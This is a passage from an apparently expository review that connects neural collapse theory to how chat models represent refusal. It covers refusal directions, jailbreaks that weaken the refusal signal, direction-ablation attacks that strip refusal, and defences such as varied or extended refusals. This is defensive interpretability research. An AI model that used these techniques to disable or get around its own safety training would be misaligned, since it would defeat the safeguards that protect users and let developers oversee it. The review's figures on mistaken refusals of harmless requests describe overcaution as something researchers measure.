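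Abrahao repeated the analysis on OLMo-2-1B, another open model, with four success criteria set in advance. The results met three and narrowly missed the fourth, which required a clustering metric to worsen by a set amount after its early best. The category share was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after a billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion and 12.4% after 1.3 trillion, and it ended at 10.8%. Abrahao had defined the categories by clustering the final model's token means, which might exaggerate a late recovery, but grouping tokens by part of speech gave the same rise, fall and partial recovery.

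These results conflict with Wu and Papyan's 2024 study, where larger models and longer training brought language models closer to collapse, though never all the way. In Abrahao's measurements, larger models were no closer, and most of training undid the early clustering. The metric probably explains some of the disagreement, but the models also differed. Wu and Papyan trained small models for up to ten passes on simple stories, where fewer continuations make sense, so those models may really have collapsed further. Calculating Abrahao's three shares for the TinyStories models would show how much of the 2024 trend remains.

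Architecture also affects neural collapse. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) changes the attention layers so that they can directly control how much the token vectors within a text vary. This change increased the variance between next-token classes, which in some models exceeded the variance within classes.

### Meaning before symmetry

Language models clearly learn similarities in meaning between long contexts that have different next tokens, but neural collapse theory predicts that they would not. Almost every context of a few hundred words is unique, so it appears in the training data with only one continuation. For such contexts, the theory predicts features that depend only on the next token.

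*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this in three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an identity number, a colour and a shape. For example, the correct output for "768 dark_red small_circle" is "red_circle". The language has 800 inputs and eight possible outputs. Under the loss, "red_circle" is no more similar to "red_square" than to "blue_star".

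The researchers compared the inner products of the features with two ideal patterns, one in which similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share, and one, matching a simplex frame, in which it depends only on whether they have the same output. Small transformers came close to the first pattern after about 30 passes through the data and had moved towards the simplex frame by 10,000. Larger models followed both patterns more closely, so the early structure was not due to a lack of dimensions.

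Of the other two languages, one had a simple sentence grammar, with some outputs more common than others, and one had a nested grammar. Features again reflected shared categories early on and later lost much of this structure. But the models did not fully reach the symmetric pattern, and narrower models kept more of the categories under the nested grammar.

A simpler model without attention behaves the same way. It adds up a learned vector for each word in the input and rescales the sum to unit length. Two inputs that both contain "dark_red" share part of their features, so training on one also changes the other's features. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first training step pushes the features towards the pattern of shared attributes. They also proved that every global minimum is a simplex frame. Without the rescaling, the model keeps the attribute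 pattern.

Abrahao, by contrast, found that category structure partly returned in most of the real models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ordinary pretraining never approaches the state the theorem describes. Zhao and colleagues trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times, and acknowledge that training on fresh text may behave differently. Their experiments still show that a network can learn meaningful similarities even when collapse is its eventual optimum. If language models stop training well before reaching that optimum, they would keep these similarities.

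### Text classifiers with few labels

Collapse is more plausible when developers turn a language model into a classifier with a few labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Each text has a single correct label, there are far more dimensions than classes, and repeated passes through the data are common. Súkeník and colleagues say their theorem's condition of one label per input is realistic for sentiment analysis, spam detection and harmful-content classification. But their experiments on film reviews ran for 5,000 passes, and fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) usually takes far fewer.

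Hill, LaBonte and colleagues measured NC1 during ordinary fine-tuning in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They trained BERT-Base, an older language model, to detect toxic comments and, separately, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. NC1 fell in the first few passes through the training data and then levelled off. It had not approached zero after more than three times the usual number of training steps, and its value on the training texts stayed within a factor of ten of its value on other texts.

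Hill and colleagues may have underestimated the collapse because of which features they measured. Their features for toxic comments had 168,960 dimensions, which is 220 times BERT-Base's width of 768. They therefore seem to have joined the vectors for all 220 positions in the text, whereas a BERT classifier usually uses only one of them. That single vector could collapse while the others still vary. Their image classifiers did not collapse either, and the size of those features suggests that they also measured them too early, before the network averages over positions in the image. Repeating the measurement on the vector that the final layer receives would show whether that vector collapses.

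For safety filters, the closest evidence comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They studied guard models, which are language models trained to label requests as harmful or harmless before another model answers them. "Collapse" in their title means that the two classes stop being distinguishable, which is nearly the opposite of neural collapse. Before any further training, they measured

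separation = ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖ / (s_harmful + s_harmless)

where s is the average spread within a class. In the last layer this was 0.62 for LlamaGuard-3 and 0.97 for WildGuard. If s is the average distance from the class mean, the total variance within classes was at least 2.6 times the variance between them for LlamaGuard-3, and at least 1.06 times for WildGuard. Rupa's criterion for a collapsed image classifier was a ratio below 0.01.

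These two filters were therefore very far from mapping each class to a single point, at least on the test requests. But Hossain and colleagues used only 80 prompts, many of them repeats, and neural collapse is a claim about training examples. Their measure also counts scatter in all 4,096 dimensions, whereas the usual NC1 metric would count only scatter along the line between the two class means and could be much smaller. They did not measure NC1 to NC4, so the filters may still have collapsed in the one direction that matters for the decision.

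## Is refusal a collapsed boundary between two classes?

Unlike a safety filter, a chat model has no output labelled "refuse". It declines a request by writing an apology, one token at a time. But a direction in its internal vectors seems to act like a switch for refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each model depended heavily on one such direction. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse even harmless ones. Other abilities changed little.

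This is the refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In neural collapse with two classes, every request would shrink to one of two points, "refuse" or "answer", and the refusal direction would join them. The single-direction result does not show that this has happened, because it would look the same in a model whose requests had not collapsed at all.

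### Any two groups form a simplex frame

Let μ_R be the average feature of the refused requests and μ_A that of the answered ones. Subtracting the midpoint of the two gives the centred means

m_R = (μ_R − μ_A)/2 and m_A = −(μ_R − μ_A)/2

The two centred class means have equal lengths and a cosine of −1, as a simplex frame of two vectors requires. NC2 therefore holds exactly for any two groups with different averages, just as centring fixes the average cosine of a language model's token categories. Requests about cooking and requests about travel would satisfy it, as would two random halves of one dataset.

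A difference between two averages exists in any model. Arditi and colleagues added causal evidence that refusal depends on this difference. Their evidence concerns how the network uses its features, whereas collapse concerns how tightly the features cluster (NC1) and whether the readout lines up with the class means (NC3).

For example, suppose features have two coordinates, with refused requests averaging (1, 0) and answered requests averaging (−1, 0). The table shows three ways requests might scatter around these means. The last column gives the error rate of a rule that picks the nearer mean, assuming normal distributions.

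| Scatter | Standard deviation along the line between the means | Standard deviation across it | NC1 metric | Total scatter ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Almost none |
| Stretched | 0.1 | 2 | 0.005 | 4.01 | Almost none |
| Loose | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 16% |

The refusal direction is the same in all three cases, and moving every feature along it would shift the averages by the same amount. Only the tight groups have collapsed. The usual NC1 metric can't distinguish them from the stretched groups because it measures scatter only along the line between the two means. The ratio of total scatter that Rupa uses can distinguish them.

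NC3 can also fail, even when NC2 holds perfectly. Suppose that within each group, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The best linear classifier then weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to −0.9, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels much of the scatter in the first. Its weight vector is 42 degrees away from the refusal direction.

### How tight are the two groups?

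In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring NC1. They gave chat models 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless instructions of similar length. In each layer, they looked for a direction along which activations varied much more than in the same model before chat training. They then measured Cohen's d, the distance between the two group averages along that direction divided by the standard deviation within the groups. On prompts not used to find the direction, d was between 2.7 and 3.2 for their four main models.

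For two equally large classes, if d is measured along the line between the means, the NC1 metric works out as

NC1 metric = 2/d²

A d of 3 gives 0.22. Two normal distributions that far apart still overlap, so assigning each request to the class with the nearer mean would misclassify about 7% of requests. Linear probes on the four models misclassified 4% to 10%.

The groups were often further apart when Lee and colleagues used each model's own chat formatting. Across eight models, the highest d in any layer ranged from 2.5 to 7.0, which corresponds to NC1 values from 0.32 down to 0.04. The lowest NC1 values are similar to the 0.05 that Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found in an image classifier. Their most collapsed networks had an NC1 of 0.01, which would require a d of 14.

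These conversions are rough. Lee and colleagues did not measure d along the line between the means, and they picked the layer where it was highest. They also grouped prompts by type rather than by whether the model refused. The eight models refused 30% to 90% of harmful requests, so the "harmful" group included many requests that a model had answered. Some of the separation may also reflect differences in topic and style between the datasets.

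Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured clustering in Qwen2.5-14B with silhouette scores, which compare a prompt's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the other group. The score is near 1 for collapsed groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. English prompts scored 0.36, the score of a prompt 64% as far from its own group as from the other. Belarusian prompts scored 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik. Refusal in English and Belarusian depended strongly on the English refusal direction, so one direction can control refusal even when the groups are far from collapsed.

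The wording of refusals suggests that refused requests might form a tighter group than answered ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B refuse with a narrow set of near-identical replies. This is a collapse of the text, but it could affect the features too. The final layer turns a feature of a few thousand numbers into more than 100,000 token scores, so two requests with exactly the same scores almost certainly have the same final feature. If every refusal began with the same token probabilities, all refused requests would share one point in the last layer just before the reply. Answers open with many different words, so answered requests would stay spread out, and this would not be neural collapse, which requires both groups to shrink.

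### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effect on refusal instead of computing them by subtracting averages. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights, and every direction in it should influence refusal. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions. In higher-dimensional cones, more of the sampled directions had little effect, especially in small models.

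Part of this result could arise even if refusal depended on a single direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever a feature's first coordinate is large. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one, or any combination with positive weights, raises the first coordinate. In five dimensions, five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the single direction that controls refusal. A single direction doesn't explain as easily why the model stops refusing when one of the five is missing, because that would weaken the component along that direction by only a fifth.

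Perpendicular directions can also affect each other in later layers. If a layer turns (a, b) into (a, b + a), setting a to zero changes the second coordinate of the output. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction in any layer examined. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and influenced refusal more than random directions did, though each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of several directions added up, which suggests that they belong to partly separate mechanisms. But all the searches used the same target replies, so they might have missed more distinct mechanisms.

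If requests had collapsed to two points, every difference between requests would lie along one line. An independent direction could still influence refusal by changing a component that all requests share, but it couldn't help the model tell requests apart. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing a prompt's text can weaken the component along one of their independent directions, so that component varies between inputs. Comparing the component's average on refused and answered requests would show whether the model uses it to distinguish them.

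### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal. Some cover harmful requests, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others cover requests that leave out necessary information, require abilities the model lacks or treat it as a person. One covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that call for refusal.

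In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They ranged from 0.92, between hate speech and crime, to −0.06, between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals. Sampling noise explains little of this variation, since directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

A typical cosine of about 0.5 is weak evidence that the refusals are similar, because ten of the directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average of that pool and the ten refusal averages were the corners of a regular simplex, any two directions would be two sides of an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of exactly 0.5. The ten directions have an average cosine of 0.59, but individual pairs vary widely. The four narrower safety categories have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another, while the general safety direction has a cosine of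 only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. Refusals are therefore grouped by reason, which fits neither a single refused point nor a regular simplex.

Joad and colleagues then removed a direction derived from safety refusals and measured how often the models still refused. Gemma had refused all of these test prompts beforehand. The table shows six of the categories.

| Category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
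|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no definite answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Leaves out information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

Refusals unrelated to safety therefore depend partly on something else. The comparison is clearest for Gemma because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour. The other two models may not have refused all of them to begin with.

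Strengthening a direction had a much more uniform effect. Almost any of the 11, if strong enough, made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The style of refusal still varied. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a shared core. They used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma's activations into 16,384 learned components, and ranked these by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered ones. In each of three layers, 878 to 893 components ranked in the top 1,000 for every category. Using the same harmless prompts for most categories probably inflates this overlap.

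The mistaken refusals provide a more direct test of collapse. If all refused requests had collapsed to one point, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused would be at that point too. The direction from answered harmless requests to wrongly refused ones would then be the same as the direction from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. In layer 20 of Gemma, the cosine between these directions was only about 0.10. The two kinds of refused request were therefore in quite different places in this middle layer, though the remaining layers might still bring them together.

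### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

The requests a model refuses are usually harmful, so the refusal direction could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared these with harmful requests that it refuses and harmless requests that it answers, at two positions in the prompt.

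At the last token of the user's instruction, requests clustered by harmfulness, and a harmful request that the model answered was closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last chat-formatting token before the reply, requests clustered by whether the model refused or answered, and the same request was closer to the answered harmless ones. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was greatest in the late layers.

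Strengthening either direction makes a model refuse, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have different effects. They described a harmless request and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Commenting on an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply trigger words associated with refusal.

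At the final position, Zhao, Huang and colleagues report that wrongly refused harmless requests are closer to refused harmful requests than to answered harmless ones, which partly conflicts with the results of Joad and colleagues. With a cosine of 0.10, this could hold for the averages only if the wrongly refused average were more than five times as far from the answered average as the refused harmful average is, which seems unlikely. The two teams used different models and prompts, and distance and cosine can rank neighbours differently.

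Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison on 15 models. Their main test uses requests that one model refuses and another answers. A score that depends only on the request ranks these requests in the same order for both models, so it can't predict both models' choices. Scores from the end of the instruction behaved much like this, while scores from just before the reply followed each model's own decision. This supports the separation, although it would be hard to distinguish a judgement about harm from a tendency to refuse that all the models share.

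The harmfulness signal was not very robust. For all 15 models, a classifier that uses only word frequencies ranked reworded requests by harm better than Zhao, Huang and colleagues' original detector. The detector may respond largely to topic and wording. The best signal from just before the reply detected 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. However, this gain came from tracking the refusal decision more finely.

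### What remains when refusal fails

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) collected 378 pairs of requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. In each pair, the model refused the plain request but answered a disguised version. They measured the average size of the refusal-related signal in the middle layers.

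| Model | Plain request, refused | Disguised request, answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.397 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0086 | 0.0062 |

The signal fell by 44% in Llama 2 and 28% in Llama 3, but much of it remained. Yin and colleagues trace the difference to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Successful jailbreaks suppressed some heads in the early layers, while others in the middle layers stayed active. The averages ignore sign, though, so even random activity would give a positive number. Measuring the signal on harmless requests would provide a useful comparison.

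Stronger evidence comes from a detector that reads these activations. Yin and colleagues compared it with a baseline that counted the model's own refusals as detections. They scored both with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Averaged across ten datasets, the detector scored 0.85 against the baseline's 0.47 for Gemma-2B, and 0.89 against 0.80 for Llama-3-8B. However, Mishra and colleagues cite a conflicting result from Ball and colleagues (2026), who found that effective jailbreaks suppress the representation of harmfulness as well.

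Some models may lose the refusal signal even when a harmful request isn't disguised. According to *First Token Matters* (2026), reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, keep part of the signal while reading a harmful request, but it drops abruptly as they begin to reply. The paper calls this drop "onset refusal collapse", which is different from neural collapse.

A harmful request that a model answers resembles a forgotten class that a probe can still detect, although unlearning changes the network's weights and a jailbreak changes only the input. Both cases need a baseline, because a probe can still detect a class in a classifier retrained without it. Similarly, a language model has to represent that a request is about explosives to understand it, even if it was never trained to refuse. The word-frequency result suggests that much of what looks like a surviving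 judgement of harm could be ordinary knowledge of the topic.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured NC1 to NC4 on the requests a chat model refuses and those it answers. The existing measurements mostly use middle layers and sort prompts by type. Yin and colleagues, for example, took the refusal direction from layer 12 of Llama 3 and layer 14 of Llama 2. Neural collapse, however, concerns the features that the final layer receives for training examples.

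The missing experiment would take requests from a model's own safety training, along with new ones for comparison, and sort them by whether the model refused or answered. For each request, researchers would record the vector that the final layer receives just before the first token of the reply. They could then compute NC1 both along the line between the two group means and over all dimensions. Reporting the scatter of each group separately would show whether only the refused group is tight.

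NC2 would be uninformative for two groups, but one could test it by treating each reason for refusal as its own class. Testing NC3 requires a substitute for class weights, because a chat model has no weight vectors for "refuse" and "answer". One substitute is the average output weight vector of tokens that typically open a refusal, minus the average for tokens that open an answer. Mishra and colleagues already use a set of eight refusal openers, including "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", to estimate how likely a model is to refuse. NC4 would hold if the nearer class mean predicts whether the model refuses, including on requests it wrongly refuses or wrongly answers.

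Taking the same measurements on the model before safety training, and on two topics unrelated to refusal, would provide baselines. If safety training collapses the boundary, NC1 should fall well below both baselines as training proceeds, and wrongly refused requests should move to the same point as harmful ones. A probe on the final features should also no longer be able to predict why the model refused. That last prediction looks doubtful for refusals with different wording, because a model about to write "I don't understand" must have a different final feature from one about to write "I cannot help with that" once their next-token probabilities differ.

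## Does refusal training itself make refusal easy to remove?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals, and most of these refusals open with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps explain Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations. If so, part of the weakness comes from the training data, and developers could reduce it by varying how refusals begin. The evidence comes from OLMo-2 1B, a small open chat model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations.

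### Measuring concentration

The refusal direction is the average of N vectors, one for each of N harmful requests. Each vector is the model's activation just before the reply, minus the average activation on harmless requests. To see how far the individual vectors share that direction, Labunets makes them the rows of a matrix and computes its stable rank (as before, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares). This equals the total squared length of the rows divided by the part that lies along the strongest direction. If ten rows of length 1 all point the same way, the stable rank is 10/10 = 1. If five point one way and five point at right angles to them, it is 10/5 = 2.

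Removing the strongest direction from every row leaves a fraction 1 − 1/(stable rank) of the total squared length. This is 9% when the stable rank is 1.1, half when it is 2 and two thirds when it is 3. Single-direction removal should therefore work less well at a higher stable rank if the remaining directions also contribute to refusal, but they may not. Labunets points out that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction affects behaviour, and some of the spread could reflect the topics of the requests.

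### From repeated openings to one direction

Suppose a training refusal begins with the token r. Let h be the final-layer feature just before the reply, w_k the weight vector of token k and p_k the probability that the model currently gives it. The cross-entropy loss on the first token is −ln(p_r), and its gradient with respect to h is

g = −w_r + Σ p_k w_k

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h towards w_r and away from the weight vectors of the tokens the model currently predicts. For example, if the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1, and the refusal begins with "I", the push is 0.9(w_I − w_Sure). If a thousand requests share this prediction and this target, training pushes all thousand features in the same direction.

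Training moves features only indirectly, though, by changing the weights. A small step on one example changes that example's feature by about −η J Jᵀ g, where η is the step size and J describes how the feature responds to each weight. Because J varies between requests, the same gradient g can move their features in different directions. Labunets therefore also measured the actual movement by taking one tiny training step on each example, recording the change in its activations, and then restoring the weights.

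The repetition in the targets has an exact measure. Let E be a table with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Labunets proves that

stable rank of E = 1 / (frequency of the most common first token)

The entry of EᵀE for tokens j and k counts the refusals that begin with both. Each refusal begins with only one token, so EᵀE is diagonal, and its diagonal entry for k is the number of refusals that begin with k. These counts are the squared singular values of E. They add up to N, and the largest is the count for the most common first token, so dividing N by that count gives the result.

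If 72 of 80 refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 80/72, or about 1.1, no matter how the other eight begin. If the 80 refusals are split evenly among 16 opening tokens, each token begins five refusals and the stable rank is 80/5, or 16.

Chat models' own refusals are close to the concentrated extreme. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful instructions. Both phrases start with "I", so the stable rank is at most 1.04. Varying the wording does not necessarily raise it much. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes safety training on 20 refusal templates chosen for variety, but many of them begin with "I", such as "I can't assist with that" and "I must decline that request." If 17 of 20 equally common templates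 began with that token, the stable rank would be only 1.18.

The gradients are also less varied than the targets, because they include the model's predictions. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to "I" as the opening of every reply, and training uses m other openings equally often. Every gradient then contains the same vector w_I, the weight vector for "I". If all the weight vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long, the stable rank of the gradients is 2m/(m + 1), which is 1 for a single opening, 1.88 for 16, and stays below 2 for any number.

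### The experiments on OLMo

Labunets first used 60 harmful requests to follow the refusal direction through the model's released training stages. The base model rarely refused. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written replies, it had a working refusal direction, which changed little during preference training and reinforcement learning. But removing that direction had a much smaller effect right after supervised fine-tuning than at the later stages, even though the stable ranks were similar. So stable rank can't be the only thing that determines how easily refusal can be removed.

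The next experiment compared the refusal vectors with the changes that a training step produces. On seven sets of 60 prompts, both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, far below the maximum of 60. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards a harmful answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. Much of this follows from the gradient formula, since if a model is already likely to begin with "I", its activations must move away from w_I for it to begin with anything else.

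The match was only partial in layer 7, where Labunets found removal most effective. The strongest direction of the training changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.56 is well above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of 56 degrees. How much the remaining directions overlapped depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal. All these steps started from the finished model, so they show that refusal training can push activations along such a direction, but not how the direction first formed.

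Labunets then varied the target openings while keeping the model and 80 harmful requests fixed. The stable rank of the gradients rose as the number of openings increased from 1 to 16. In the last layer, layer 15, the rank soon levelled off, which Labunets attributes to the unchanging predictions. In layer 7, the rank was about 2.3 times as high as in layer 15, and this ratio stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across all nine settings.

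A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which variety in the last layer must carry over to earlier ones. If one invertible linear map carries every request's gradient back to the earlier layer, the stable rank can change by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the map's largest stretch divided by its smallest. A real transformer applies a different map to each request. The best approximation by a single map, restricted to 20 directions, had a relative error of 59%, and its κ of 15.4 would allow the stable rank to change by a factor of up to 238. The theorem therefore does not predict the twofold rise that Labunets measured.

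Labunets selected nine groups of 80 requests that the model refused, to compare stable rank with the effect of removing the refusal direction. The refusals supplied by the dataset had between 1 and 16 different openings per group. Groups with more openings had refusal vectors of higher stable rank. For these groups, removing the refusal direction increased harmful answers less and reduced refusals slightly less. However, the groups contained different requests, so those with more varied openings may also have covered more varied topics. The model's own openings were much less varied than the dataset's.

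The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by using the same 40 harmless chemistry questions throughout. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 refusal openings spread as evenly as possible across the questions. By the lemma, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. Labunets compared the copies, each at its first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had refusal vectors of higher stable rank, especially in the middle and late layers, and lost fewer refusals when Labunets removed one direction.

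Labunets also tracked the effect throughout training for two of the conditions. The largest fall in the refusal rate was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. If these rates refer to the 40 training questions, the falls equal 22 and 15 lost refusals, a difference small enough that repeated runs could change it.

This is reasonable evidence that the openings matter in one small model with English prompts. The derivation covers supervised training on the first token and leaves out later tokens and preference training. The attack used a direction computed from the same prompts on which Labunets tested it, which favours the attacker. However, Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction. A stable rank of 3 may protect refusal against that but not against the removal of several directions.

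### A few tokens deep

Labunets's explanation concerns the directions in which training pushes the model. Qi and colleagues had earlier shown that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. When they compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers, the two gave very different probabilities for the first few tokens but much more similar probabilities for later ones.

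They also showed that a model with no safety training can look much safer if its reply starts with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful instructions. When the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can achieve most of its aim by raising the probability of the opening words.

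In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why training would take this shortcut. They prove that if the base model is almost certain of each later token in a refusal, the gradients at those positions are close to zero. This is because the total coefficient on w_r is −(1 − p_r), which has a magnitude of 0.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. In their measurements, base models gave later tokens probabilities of around 0.5, so the magnitude is still about 0.5. The later positions therefore contribute more than they would in the theorem's near-certain case, and Labunets's analysis leaves these positions out.

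Training can make refusal hold beyond the first few tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, using example replies that start as a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. For replies that began with five tokens of a harmful answer, this training reduced the rate of harmful output from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model learns to assess the user's intent before deciding whether to refuse, and the effect of training spreads across that assessment.

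Training a model to refuse deeper into a reply does not necessarily make its refusals more varied, however. In Qi and colleagues' example, the reply switches from a harmful answer to "I cannot fulfill your request", which is still a stock opening. A model could learn to refuse at any point in a reply and still depend on one direction to do it. Qi and colleagues tested their deeper training against manipulated prompts, reply openings and sampling settings, and against further fine-tuning, but not against the removal of a direction.

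*First Token Matters* examined reasoning models derived from Llama and Qwen that nearly always began their replies with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they eventually refused. Making the reply begin with "Safety" instead cut unsafe answers from 49% to 20% in one model and from 37% to 4% in another. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better. This supports the view that the start of a reply has a large influence on safety, but the shared openings are a problem for Labunets's explanation. If refusals and answers both begin with "Okay", training on the first token pushes both groups towards the same weight vector and does not train the model to separate them. Any refusal direction in such models would have to come from later tokens or from an earlier stage of training.

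### Longer and more varied refusals

Before Labunets's analysis, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) that short, formulaic refusals make refusal easy to remove. They wrote extended refusals that give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then give an ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 of these, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions and replies. The table gives refusal rates before and after they removed the most damaging direction they could find that left the model coherent.

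| Model | Ordinary refusals, before → after | Extended refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The defence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about one point. Removing refusal then damaged the defended models more than ordinary ones, though only in the attacker's copy. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the share of coherent replies fell to 89%, and the MMLU score fell by 4.6 points.

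These results fit Labunets's explanation, because the first token of a refusal that begins by describing the topic depends on the request (a refusal about forged emails begins with "Email"). But extended refusals also differ in length and content, and they decline later in the reply, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first token. The format might also inflate the scores, because the judge labelled replies as safe or unsafe and could count a neutral overview with no refusal as safe.

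Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that the tests of extended refusals used only one direction, computed by subtracting averages. Newer attacks remove several directions or match the whole distribution of harmless activations. Brugere and colleagues take the results of Joad and colleagues to mean that different refusal directions affect how a model refuses more than whether it refuses. If so, varied openings could raise the stable rank by adding directions for style, without adding any independent safeguard. Removing the direction had a weaker effect in Labunets's fine-tuned models, which suggests that more than style changed, but a test with several directions would be more convincing.

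Varied openings can also reduce mistaken refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 refusals, together with ordinary instructions. When the refusals began with a standard refusal statement, the model answered only 40% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "blow up a balloon". With 15 differently worded statements, it answered 55% and still complied with only 2% of harmful requests. With just the explanation and no refusal statement, it answered 65% of the harmless requests, although compliance on one of the two harmful test sets rose to 6%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the share of harmless requests answered to 45%. A repeated opening can therefore cause mistaken refusals even if its words have nothing to do with refusing. Kim and Kim did not test whether varied statements make refusal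 harder to remove.

OpenAI used refusal training for o3, but *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training GPT-5 Thinking with a different method that focuses on whether the content of the reply is safe. Labunets's results may not carry over to models trained this way.

### How this differs from neural collapse

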